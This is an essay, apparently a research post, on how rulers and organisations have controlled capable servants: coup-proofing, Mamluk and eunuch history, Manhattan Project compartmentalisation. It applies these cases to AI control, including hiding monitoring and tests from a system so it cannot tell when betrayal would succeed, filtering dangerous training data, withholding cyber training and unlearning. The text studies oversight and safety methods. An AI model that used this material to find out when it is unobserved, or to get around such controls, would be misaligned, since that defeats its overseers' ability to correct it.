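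Iran couldn't take full advantage, although it was richer and had three times as many people. Its new revolutionary government distrusted the regular army, which the United States had trained under the Shah. The government credited early successes to religious volunteers, even though the regular units were noticeably more skilful.

As defeat became a real possibility, Saddam changed his methods. After meeting with his commanders in March 1987, he expanded the Republican Guard to 28 brigades, from little more than one in 1980. He brought in competent officers and drafted college students, but kept some units near Baghdad. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, uses declassified documents to argue that changes in promotion, training and command made the army much better late in the war. After the war he went back to his old methods, and the army fought badly again in 1991.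 Since Iraq's culture and type of government had not changed, these shifts in performance are strong evidence that the restrictions had weakened the army.

Bharadvaj and Woods, however, think Iraq survived mostly because of foreign support, and they also stress Iraq's use of chemical weapons. The two accounts are compatible, because foreign help explains how Iraq lasted long enough to launch its late attacks, and a better army can explain why those attacks succeeded.

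Relaxing his restrictions may also have been less risky for Saddam than it looks. *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (Talmadge and Piplani, 2016) finds that coups become less likely during long wars between states, because war blocks many of the ways officers plot. A ruler can therefore sometimes lift restrictions when he most needs to, but he can't quickly replace experienced officers he has killed or dismissed.

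### The Red Army purge

The Soviet leader Joseph Stalin purged his army's high command in the late 1930s. In June 1937 a secret court condemned Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, one of the army's leading thinkers, and seven other commanders. All eight were shot immediately. By early 1939 three of the five Soviet marshals were dead, and Stalin had removed most of the men who had commanded armies, corps and divisions. No reliable evidence of a military plot has ever emerged.

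In November 1939 the Soviet Union attacked Finland. It won after three and a half months, but about 127,000 of its soldiers were dead or missing, compared with some 25,000 Finnish dead. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and by the end of the year the Red Army had lost around three million men, most of them missing or captured.

The purge is a plausible cause of both. The dead commanders included several with the best understanding of tank warfare, and the survivors had learned that initiative could be fatal. Talmadge lists the Soviet Union of 1937 to 1941 among the states that ran their armies mainly to prevent coups. Evidence on ordinary soldiers is also consistent with this explanation. Lyall and Zhukov (2025) find that Soviet divisions with larger sections of the NKVD, the political police, had higher death rates but won fewer medals for bravery, which they treat as a sign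 of initiative. Coercion at the front had a larger effect where soldiers had been more exposed to repression before the war.

The main objection is that Stalin's purge removed a smaller share of the army's officers than historians once believed. Older estimates put the share between a quarter and a half. The historian Roger Reese, using Soviet archives, put the share dismissed for political reasons at under a tenth in either year. About 34,000 officers lost their posts, and the army had taken back roughly a third of them by 1940. Meanwhile, the army grew from about 1.5 million men to about 5 million, which would have left it badly short of experienced officers even without the purge.

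Other evidence also counts against the purge as the explanation. Soviet forces under Georgy Zhukov crushed a Japanese army in Mongolia in August 1939, after the worst of the killing. The Soviet army in Finland improved within weeks once it stopped to retrain and brought up more artillery. Stalin also ignored repeated warnings of the German attack in 1941. Germany had beaten France in six weeks the year before, although nobody had purged the French army.

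The purge probably explains some of the poor planning and timidity, especially among senior commanders, who suffered the highest proportion of losses. It explains much less of the scale of the disaster in 1941, which had several causes, each sufficient on its own. Stalin later gave commanders more freedom, as Germany became a greater threat to him than his own generals.

### Literate eunuchs in Ming China

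The Ming emperors of China first restricted their palace servants and later educated them. The dynasty's founder, the Hongwu emperor (reigned 1368–1398), knew that eunuchs had dominated emperors in earlier dynasties. According to the dynasty's official history, he forbade his own eunuchs to learn to read. In 1384 he put up an iron tablet threatening death to any eunuch who interfered in government. Some historians doubt that he fully enforced the reading ban, because a few of his eunuchs seem to have kept records.

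The restriction left him with a great deal of work. He had abolished the post of chancellor in 1380, also for fear of treachery, and had to deal with the government's paperwork himself. In one eight-day period he received more than a thousand memorials (written reports and requests from officials).

His successors wanted help, so the Yongle emperor used eunuchs as envoys and spies, and put one of them, Zheng He, in command of large fleets that sailed as far as East Africa. In about 1426 the Xuande emperor opened a school inside the palace, where leading scholars taught two or three hundred boys at a time.

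With the graduates' help, the emperor could handle the paperwork without a chancellor. Senior officials called grand secretaries read the memorials and attached suggested replies. The emperor approved some himself, and eunuchs copied out the rest in red ink on his behalf. The eunuchs also gave him a second group of administrators, who could check on the officials. Eunuchs had no children to enrich and depended entirely on his favour, so they seemed unlikely to start a rival dynasty. Nobody has measured how much this arrangement helped, but later emperors kept the school.

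The arrangement depended on the emperor paying attention. In 1435 the throne passed to a boy of seven, who was devoted to his eunuch tutor, Wang Zhen. The boy's grandmother and a few old grand secretaries held Wang back at first. After she died in 1442, Wang took control of the replies to memorials, had opponents jailed and is said to have removed the iron tablet.

In 1449 the Mongol leader Esen attacked the northern frontier. Wang urged the emperor, now 21, to lead the army in person, against the advice of senior officials. The army set out in early August with poor supplies and turned back without a major battle. Chroniclers report that Wang changed the route home to keep the soldiers from trampling his own estates. On 1 September the Mongols caught the army camped without water at Tumu. They destroyed it and captured the emperor, and Wang died there.

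Literacy gave Wang access to government documents, but what followed depended more on the emperor's age and trust in him. The palace school may not have taught Wang at all. According to the official history, he went there as a boy, but in another tradition he was a failed schoolteacher who accepted castration to enter the palace. Wei Zhongxian, the most powerful eunuch of the 1620s, was reportedly illiterate and relied on colleagues to read for him. A reading ban would therefore have been weak protection against an emperor's favourite.

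Control of soldiers probably made eunuchs more dangerous than literacy did. Several centuries before the Ming, Tang eunuchs commanded the palace army, chose several emperors and murdered at least one. No Ming eunuch replaced the dynasty, which lasted almost two centuries after Tumu.

### The Mamluks of Egypt

Muslim rulers used enslaved soldiers, known as Mamluks, from the ninth century on. According to *al-Mamluk Takeover*, an essay that compares Mamluks with AI systems, a ruler bought foreign boys, usually Turks, who had no local family or allies. They spent ten to fifteen years learning warfare, administration and Arabic, and converted to Islam. The ruler then freed them and gave them income from land.

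He limited what they could pass on, not their abilities. Their land returned to the state when they died, and their sons, as freeborn Muslims, could not become Mamluks. This made it hard for any one soldier to found a powerful family, but a group of them could still act together.

In the 1240s al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, was afraid of his relatives and bought about a thousand boys to train as soldiers. He housed them together on an island in the Nile. The British in India would have thought this reckless, since living and training together made the soldiers loyal to one another. In the short run the policy worked. Louis IX of France invaded in 1249, and al-Salih died during the campaign, but his Mamluks defeated the crusaders and captured Louis.

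Al-Salih's son Turanshah then arrived to take the throne and threatened to purge the senior Mamluks. They killed him on 2 May 1250, about a month after Louis surrendered, and soon ruled Egypt themselves. The timing fits the guardianship model, which predicts that an able army turns on its ruler when the foreign threat fades. The killing also shows that the soldiers' loyalty was personal, since their upbringing had tied them to al-Salih but not to his son.

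In 1260 the Mamluks beat a Mongol army at Ayn Jalut in Palestine and halted the Mongol advance towards Egypt, although the Mongols had withdrawn most of their troops from the region. The historian Ibn Khaldun later saw the Mamluks' arrival as God's rescue of Islam. Al-Salih's choice thus helped to defend the country, though it turned out badly for his dynasty. The dynasty might also have fallen with weaker soldiers, because Louis could have conquered Egypt in 1250.

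### How selection distorts the evidence

Several researchers have found that rulers divide their forces because they fear a coup. If rulers weaken armies mostly where a coup is already likely, many coups will happen despite the restrictions, making the restrictions look less effective than they are.

But Sudduth's *Coup Risk, Coup-Proofing and Leader Survival* finds that rulers take fewer steps against the army as the risk of a coup rises, because those steps may provoke one. Turanshah's murder is an example of what they fear, and Stalin could risk his purge partly because he was already secure. If secure rulers do most of the purging, their survival makes purges look more effective than they are. The findings may concern different kinds of risk. A long history of coups gives a ruler reason to build a second army over many years, while an immediate threat makes it dangerous to dismiss anyone.

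The bias could run either way, which may explain why studies disagree about whether coup-proofing works. Powell (2012), in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, used global data from 1961 to 2000 and found that it does. In Sudduth's account of his results, larger paramilitary forces were associated with fewer coups, but dividing the armed forces into more organisations had no effect. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that sophisticated methods give rulers time but leave the underlying risk high.

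Brown, Fariss and McMahon argue in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* that rulers make up for weak armies by seeking allies and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A state that avoids defeat this way will seem to have lost little by weakening its soldiers, although its allies and its enemies' civilians may suffer heavily.

The evidence about able servants is biased because people remember the harm they did more than their useful work. Al-Salih's family had employed Mamluks for about eighty years before the coup of 1250, but few people outside the field know about those years. The scholars who wrote the Ming histories competed with eunuchs for influence, so they had much more reason to record Wang Zhen's crimes than to praise a eunuch who managed the paperwork well.

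The later Mamluk state is a partial check on this bias, because historians can count all its rulers instead of only the famous ones. *al-Mamluk Takeover* counts 47 sultans in 267 years, an average of 5.7 years. Each new sultan replaced his predecessor's senior Mamluks with his own men and bought more boys to train. Soldiers close to the sultans overthrew many of them, but the state survived until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

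## Telling workers only what their own task requires

A controller can leave a worker's skills and tools alone and withhold only the wider context, such as what the work is for and how it fits with everyone else's. Security officials call this compartmentalisation, or the need-to-know rule. It seems to reduce a worker's usefulness less than the restrictions that rulers put on their soldiers, because a clerk who doesn't know what her figures mean can still add them up correctly.

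### Groves's rule

From September 1942, General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He wanted each person to understand their own part in the effort, "that, and nothing more", according to a memoir extract in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood* (2025). More than 600,000 people worked on the project at some point, and Borpujari (2021) notes that its administrators kept its objective from most of them.

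According to the Nuclear Museum, an online archive on the Manhattan Project, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, censors read the mail. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that scientists had to "volunteer" to leave their letters unsealed, because the government had no right to censor mail inside the United States.

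In Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), Groves explains his fear that an enemy could work out the secret from small pieces of information. A worker who knew only one piece could betray only that piece. Groves wanted to keep the work secret from Germany and from the Soviet Union, then an ally. But secrecy also protected the project's leaders at home. Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, points out that German knowledge of the project probably couldn't have stopped it, whereas Congress could have cut off its funding. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel threatened to attack the budget unless officials told him the secret. They refused, and he eventually backed down.

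Many of the scientists disliked the rule, and at Los Alamos they won a partial exception. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly colloquia where people from different groups could discuss their problems. In June 1943 he wrote a policy intended as a compromise between Groves's rule and the free exchange most scientists wanted. The arrangement let more people see the whole design but kept them together on an isolated site.

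Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, still gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy of it. Fuchs worked on the theory of that design, so he would have had access to much of what he passed on even under a strict need-to-know rule. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, also spied for the Soviets, but his sketches were far cruder. That suggests the rule can limit what a junior worker betrays, although Greenglass also knew much less physics.

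People also worked around security measures that slowed them down. Soon after the war, the man who decided which Los Alamos documents to declassify grew tired of walking to the guarded library. He put copies of everything in nine filing cabinets in his office, all with the same combination. Feynman opened them one Saturday by guessing that a scientist would use the digits of the mathematical constant *e*.

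### A computing group that learned what its numbers meant

The best-known evidence of compartmentalisation's drawbacks comes from a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos. They operated the IBM punched-card machines that the laboratory used to simulate implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. For each small step of simulated time, they carried a deck of cards from machine to machine to add, multiply and sort the numbers. The Army had picked them for their technical ability but told them nothing about the purpose of their work.

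By Feynman's account, the group had finished three problems in nine months when he took it over. He asked Oppenheimer to get permission from the security officers, then gave the soldiers a lecture on what they were calculating. They were thrilled to learn they were helping to fight the war. They began inventing better methods and working at night without supervision, and they finished nine problems in the next three months.

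That is a ninefold rise, from one problem every three months to three a month. But Feynman was speaking from memory some thirty years later, and historians at Los Alamos have since found a smaller change. Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, counts eight implosion problems finished by the end of 1944, or about 0.9 a month from the machines' arrival in early April. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, counts twelve from April to July 1945, or three a month. On these figures, output rose by a factor of about 3.4.

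Other things changed too:

- In January 1945 Feynman replaced Stanley Frankel, who had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he had stopped supervising anybody.
- From November 1944 the group had special IBM machines that could multiply three numbers together, and some could divide. Previously the operators had to divide by looking up a reciprocal in a separate deck of cards and multiplying by it.
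- The operators had more practice, and the first test of the bomb was approaching.
- Archer thinks the lecture probably took place in April 1945, just after a month in which the group finished nothing. Some improvement was likely after such a bad month, and some of the problems completed in April may have been well under way before it.

The group also began to run two or three problems at once on cards of different colours, so that machines no longer stood idle. Archer considers this a major part of the speedup. Lewis credits the soldiers with the idea, and they may have had it because they finally understood the work, so this gain may be partly due to the lecture. Nobody can now separate these influences. The lecture probably helped, but the factor of nine is much too high as an estimate of how much secrecy had slowed the work.

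A second group at Los Alamos offers a rough comparison. About 25 people, mostly women, did calculations on desktop machines, and according to Lewis nobody gave them a similar talk. In an interview at the Nuclear Museum, one of them recalled knowing only that the work was connected with the war and might end it quickly. The group was still productive. In a race that Feynman arranged in 1944, it kept up with the punched-card machines for two days, until the women got tired.

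The difference between the two jobs may explain this. A supervisor broke each hand calculation into small steps, wrote instructions for each step and had the group run important calculations twice, so the women had little to redesign. The soldiers managed a long process in which machines jammed and numbers went wrong, so an operator's own ideas could save weeks.

One such idea came shortly before the first bomb test, when the group had about a month to simulate the final design. Feynman ordered the soldiers to run only that problem. He returned from a few days away to find them running decks of three colours, and when he objected, they told him to get out. The soldiers had noticed that a mistake on one card affected only the neighbouring cards at the next step, and then spread slowly through the deck. So they quickly reran about ten cards around the mistake while the full deck of fifty carried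 on, then replaced the bad cards with the corrected ones. They finished in time. Workers who knew only that they had to run one problem would have had to stop and start again.

### The danger at Oak Ridge

Not knowing the purpose of the work was far more dangerous at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that separated uranium-235, the explosive kind, from ordinary uranium. Senior staff knew what they were separating but not how a bomb worked, and most workers didn't even know what they were separating. They kept getting the measurements of uranium-235 wrong, despite written instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see for himself, over the Army's objections.

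Segrè saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution through the plant and learned, when he asked, that they planned to handle the purified material the same way. The Army had worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and concluded that the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, which makes them far more likely to split uranium. In solution, a small fraction of the amount needed for a bomb could start a chain reaction and kill the people nearby.

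Los Alamos sent Feynman to Oak Ridge to explain how to prevent an accidental chain reaction by adding cadmium to absorb neutrons and keeping containers apart. An officer asked him to give the staff the rules without the physics. Feynman replied that nobody could follow the rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the physics. A colonel agreed. The Oak Ridge engineers then formed groups to do their own calculations and redesigned the plant.

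Feynman may have embellished this story, in which he is the hero, but its explanation of the danger is sound. People at Oak Ridge knew where the uranium would accumulate, and people at Los Alamos knew what water does to neutrons, but nobody had noticed the danger because recognizing it required knowing both.

Dividing up knowledge can quickly hide such connections. Suppose a project has ten important facts, and management splits its staff into two groups that know five each. A spy in one group can steal only half the facts. Of the 45 possible pairs of facts, 20 are still together in one group, so the staff can make 44% of the discoveries that need two facts, but only 17% of those that need three. With five groups of two, a spy gets 20% of the facts, and the staff can make 11% of the two-fact discoveries and none of the three-fact ones. Someone at the top may still know everything, as Groves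 did, but that person has to notice every connection alone.

### Whether secrecy delayed the bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard, who had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, was the rule's most persistent critic. After the war he claimed that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by more than a year, because scientists who could not talk to one another were slow to see that they could separate enough uranium-235. Groves argued in his memoir that the rule had instead made the project more efficient, because it made people "stick to their knitting" rather than follow their curiosity.

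Both men had other reasons for their views. In an interview at the Nuclear Museum, Groves recalled a warning that Szilard would cause trouble because he wanted scientists to run the project. So for Szilard, secrecy was part of a larger quarrel about who was in charge. Groves was defending his own record. They were also looking at different work. A builder pouring concrete at Oak Ridge lost little by not knowing what the building was for, and Goldberg (1995) argues in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' contribution as crucial but only one of many critical parts.

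Szilard's figure is hard to accept as a charge against Groves. Leading physicists at a conference in Berkeley already considered a uranium bomb feasible by the summer of 1942, before Groves took over, so any delay in recognising this must have come earlier. Later, the supply of material held the project back. Lewis reports that the project expected to have enough uranium for only one bomb by the summer of 1945, and freer discussion among physicists would have produced that bomb sooner only if it had sped up the factories. Still, Groves allowed the colloquia at Los Alamos, which suggests that he too saw limits to his rule where people had to invent something.

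### Secret patents

A better-designed study of secrecy is based on the US Patent Office's secrecy orders during the Second World War. The office put these orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped the office from granting the patent and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing for a patent abroad. Officials lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

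In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), the economist Daniel Gross compared the inventions and technical fields affected by secrecy orders with others. Companies that had received orders shifted their later patenting away from those fields until at least 1960. The orders also held back commercial use of the inventions and reduced the number of later inventions that built on them. But the orders seem to have worked, since the technology stayed out of public view.

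This is much stronger evidence than a change in one group's pace, because Gross had thousands of cases and a comparison group. But the study wasn't an experiment. Officials chose which inventions to keep secret based on their military importance, and demand in those fields may have changed differently after the war. The study also measures a broader loss than the controller's, since the armed forces could still use a secret invention and most of the loss fell on the inventors, other companies and the public.

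Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* how such losses arise. Scientists repeat earlier work they don't know about, and findings in one field never reach people in another who could use them. In an open laboratory, scientists often hear about outside work from one well-connected colleague. In secret research, they mostly learn of it from written reports, and the need-to-know rule can stop them from discussing a result with the person best placed to explain it.

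### Intelligence agencies before and after 2001

The attacks of September 11, 2001 exposed a more urgent problem. The US government's 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that the CIA had learned in early 2000 that one al-Qaeda member, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had a US visa and that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA did not tell the FBI at the time. In June 2001, FBI agents investigating an earlier al-Qaeda bombing looked at photographs of Mihdhar with a CIA analyst. The analyst knew about the visa but didn't mention it, and later said he was not authorised to share CIA information. The government put the two men on a watchlist only in late August. Less than three weeks later, they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

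The commission blamed a culture in which officials risked punishment for sharing information and got little reward for it. It recommended replacing "need to know" with "need to share". It was more cautious about whether sharing would have prevented the attacks, because it thought investigators would have needed luck as well as skill to find the men in time, even with a search under way from late August. An earlier warning would have given them a better chance. The important facts stand out in hindsight, but at the time they were mixed in with thousands of other reports.

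Wider sharing also made secrets easier to leak. The State Department put many of its diplomatic cables on a network that soldiers and officials elsewhere in the government could search. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of the cables, along with hundreds of thousands of military reports, and gave them to WikiLeaks. The department then cut the network's access to its cables. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a young airman who looked after computer systems in Massachusetts, was arrested for posting secret documents about the war in Ukraine online.

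These leaks support Groves's rule less than they may seem to. Manning could read cables that had nothing to do with her work, whereas Feynman's soldiers learned only what their own numbers meant, and the Oak Ridge engineers learned only the physics of the danger they faced. A controller can explain a task to the people who do it without giving everyone access to every file, but it is difficult to decide in advance who will need which fact. The CIA analyst's information, for example, looked irrelevant to the FBI agents' case until somebody put the two together.

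### Keeping an AI system ignorant of its situation

The closest equivalent for AI is to keep a system from knowing who monitors it and how, or whether its current task is a test. As in the model of the ruler and his minister, the aim is to keep the agent from knowing when betrayal would succeed.

One drawback is that AI workers may not trust what developers tell them. Lukas Finnveden argues in *Being honest with AIs* (2025) that people may someday want to make deals with AI systems whose goals differ from their own, for example by promising a reward to a system that reveals its real aims. Developers control almost everything a system sees and often test it in misleading scenarios, so it may have little reason to believe such an offer.

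Workers who know only what their own task requires may also judge unfamiliar cases less well. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic said it would explain its reasoning and tell Claude what it needs to know about its situation. The company usually prefers judgement to strict rules because rules often don't cover unexpected situations, which is much like Feynman's argument to the colonel. But Anthropic also says it must balance honesty with Claude against the need to test it in artificial scenarios.

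Neither document estimates how much useful work a developer loses by withholding information from a system. For most tasks the loss is probably small, since a system can fix a spreadsheet without knowing who reviews its actions. The loss would be much larger for a system that helps build or check the monitoring, because that work requires the knowledge the developer wants to withhold.

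## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of an AI model, or removing it

Developers can also try to keep knowledge of a dangerous subject, such as the biology of pandemic viruses, out of an AI system. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. This gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. A developer can leave dangerous text out of the collection, avoid training the model in a dangerous skill later, or alter the finished model to remove dangerous knowledge.

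### Filtering the training data

AI companies publish few details of how they filter training data. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI called them "incredibly secretive". OpenAI had disclosed that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for a model it released for anyone to download, but the fullest public account comes from Biderman and her colleagues. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Some learned from ordinary text and others from text without most of the material related to biological weapons. The filtering worked as follows:

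1. A language model read 15,231 research papers that experts had selected as close to bioweapons knowledge, and listed technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After pruning, 6,178 terms remained. A simple search then cleared every training document that contained fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the total.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated how likely each was to be dangerous. Its training examples included research papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, so that it would recognise the subject in other forms.
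3. The researchers removed every document to which the classifier gave more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. They set the threshold this low because they preferred losing harmless text to missing dangerous text. To keep the amount of science roughly constant, they added other documents that the keyword search had flagged and the classifier had cleared.
4. They trained a model on what was left, repeating a little of it so that filtered and unfiltered models all saw 550 billion tokens.

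In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase, which contained more science. Using the classifier in the final phase reduced the second figure to 4.96%.

Most of the text that the strict version removed was probably harmless. In a test set, the keyword search flagged 98% of the dangerous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. That share was probably even lower on the web, where dangerous documents are much rarer than in the test set. When the researchers removed only documents that the classifier rated as more likely dangerous than not, they lost just 0.94% of the main data.

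O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The questions cover knowledge close to what a weapons maker would need, but they don't test whether anyone could build a weapon. Each has four options, so random guessing should score 25%, yet O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version that hid the options.

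| | No filter | Keyword search only | Keyword search, plus classifier in the final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Dangerous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Filtering removed between two-fifths and half of the model's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice questions, and nearly all of it when the options were hidden. The general scores in the table changed by less than two points. The higher average in the last column comes mostly from one reading test and may be due to chance. Even the most thorough use of the classifier added 0.83% to the computing needed for training.

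These are direct estimates of lost output, since the models differed only in their training data. But they may understate the loss to specialists. For their main comparison, the researchers divided MMLU into a part without biology and a part with school and college biology. They left virology out of both because its questions overlap so much with the dangerous ones. That is reasonable for testing whether a filter spares unrelated knowledge, but it means the comparison doesn't measure how much a virologist would lose. The models were also weak, scoring about 45% on MMLU, where good open models now score above 80%, so they had little knowledge of advanced science to lose.

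Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic that also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a classifier to score every document, removed those above a threshold and trained a model on the rest. Accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. General knowledge, code and prose showed no significant drop at the chosen threshold, and the results for maths were noisy. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized and don't give the share of data removed, so their result is hard to compare with that of *Deep Ignorance*.

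Chen and colleagues found that a more aggressive filter damages the model mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology. They also found that a classifier's accuracy on test documents can be misleading. The most accurate of their six classifiers on these documents was a large model with written instructions about what to flag. But when they added it as a second check, the filter slightly raised the trained model's score on dangerous knowledge instead of lowering it. They suspect that the test documents, written by another AI model, were too unlike real web pages.

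### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one sentence is a problem. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject worth keeping. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, the model received these tokens as input but was not trained to predict them. In another, the researchers replaced them with a blank.

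For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did. It also removed more medical ability. With medical tokens blanked out, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered models scored near chance on medical exams, slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology, and no worse in other subjects.

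Rathi and Radford tested whether a model needs some knowledge of a danger to refuse questions about it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtering documents might therefore make a model less useful even on subjects that the filter didn't remove.

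Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to refuse whatever was unfamiliar. The drawback is that filtered models were poor at telling one medical specialty from another, so a developer could not easily have such a model discuss neurology while refusing questions about infectious disease.

### Withholding practice at a skill

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success, and they can leave dangerous tasks out of this stage. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. Opus 5 had presumably still read a good deal about security during pretraining, so leaving out these tasks limited its practice more than its knowledge.

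Anthropic compared it with Claude Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity at the time, and with the older Claude Opus 4.8, switching off the models' safeguards for the tests. In the OSS-Fuzz test, a model had to find flaws by itself in 228 open-source projects and turn them into exploits, which are working attacks that use software flaws. In the Firefox test, it started from known crashes in an old version of the browser. ExploitBench supplied known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, and CyScenarioBench tested multi-stage attacks.

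| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with some success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: trials with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: trials with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

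Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. It matched Mythos 5 on many general tests and did better on some. If the missing practice caused the gap in exploiting flaws, Anthropic gave up very little general ability to create that gap. The pattern also suits customers, since programmers need to find flaws in their own code much more often than they need to attack someone else's.

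This was not a controlled test, however, because the two models differ in other ways. Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the more restricted version of Mythos 5. Some of the gap may therefore reflect Mythos 5's greater general ability. A complete exploit requires many steps to go right, so even a small advantage at each step could produce a large difference in the final result.

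The UK AI Security Institute found a smaller difference when it tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks. It judged Opus 5 and Mythos 5 similarly capable of attacking small company networks with weak security. Opus 5 completed one such attack in eight of ten attempts. On a network with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any model before it, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. On a simulated industrial control system, it completed more steps on average than Mythos 5, though neither finished. These networks have common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords. Attacking them probably depends more on planning and persistence than on writing difficult exploits, which may be why the missing practice mattered less.

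Anthropic withheld practice from Opus 5 and also added classifiers to block dangerous requests. While training the earlier Claude Opus 4.7, it had experimented with a more active approach called differential reduction, which aimed to lower the model's cyber abilities while preserving its others. A proper test of this approach would need a second copy of the model trained the same way except for the reduction, like the pairs Chen and colleagues used to test their filter.

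### Unlearning

A developer who filters training data must decide what is dangerous before training begins, and must train the model again to correct a mistake. The computing contract for the small models in *Deep Ignorance* cost $476,000, and training a leading model costs far more. Unlearning avoids this expense by changing a model that already exists.

One influential method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 and researchers still use as a standard of comparison. As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers called a hidden state, which carries what the model has worked out so far. RMU adjusts some of the model's parameters to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

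loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over dangerous text + α × average of ‖h − h₀‖² over ordinary text

Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer of the model being changed, and h₀ is the original model's hidden state for the same token. The double bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers. Before starting, the developer picks a random direction u and a number c that sets how far to push in that direction.

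The first part, the forget term, shrinks as the hidden states for dangerous text move towards the same meaningless point, which leaves later layers with little usable information. The second part, the retain term, grows when the model processes ordinary text differently from before. The developer uses the weight α to set how much the retain term counts relative to the forget term.

In an invented example, the forget term starts at 100 and the retain term at 0. A drastic change to the parameters would cut the forget term to 20 but raise the retain term to 3. A mild change would cut the forget term to 60 and raise the retain term to 0.5. The drastic change gives the lowest loss if α is below 16, and the mild change does if α is between 16 and 80. Above 80, leaving the model unchanged gives the lowest loss.

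The retain term protects only what the ordinary text covers. Developers often use Wikipedia articles, which contain little advanced virology, so the term does little to stop RMU from damaging that subject. Adding virology papers to the ordinary text would only partly solve this, because a model is likely to represent a paper about a vaccine and a paper about a dangerous virus in similar ways. The two terms would then pull similar hidden states in different directions. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes a related criticism, that methods like RMU disturb hidden states without regard to the useful knowledge they also carry.

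*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares nine unlearning methods with REX, a method it introduces, on three recent open models. The table gives some of the results for removing knowledge of dangerous biology from Qwen3.5, a Chinese model with 35 billion parameters.

| | Dangerous biology | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 82.4% | 85.8% |
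| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| NPO | 76.4% | 77.4% | 83.6% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 82.4% | 84.7% |
| REX | 32.4% | 77.2% | 83.3% |

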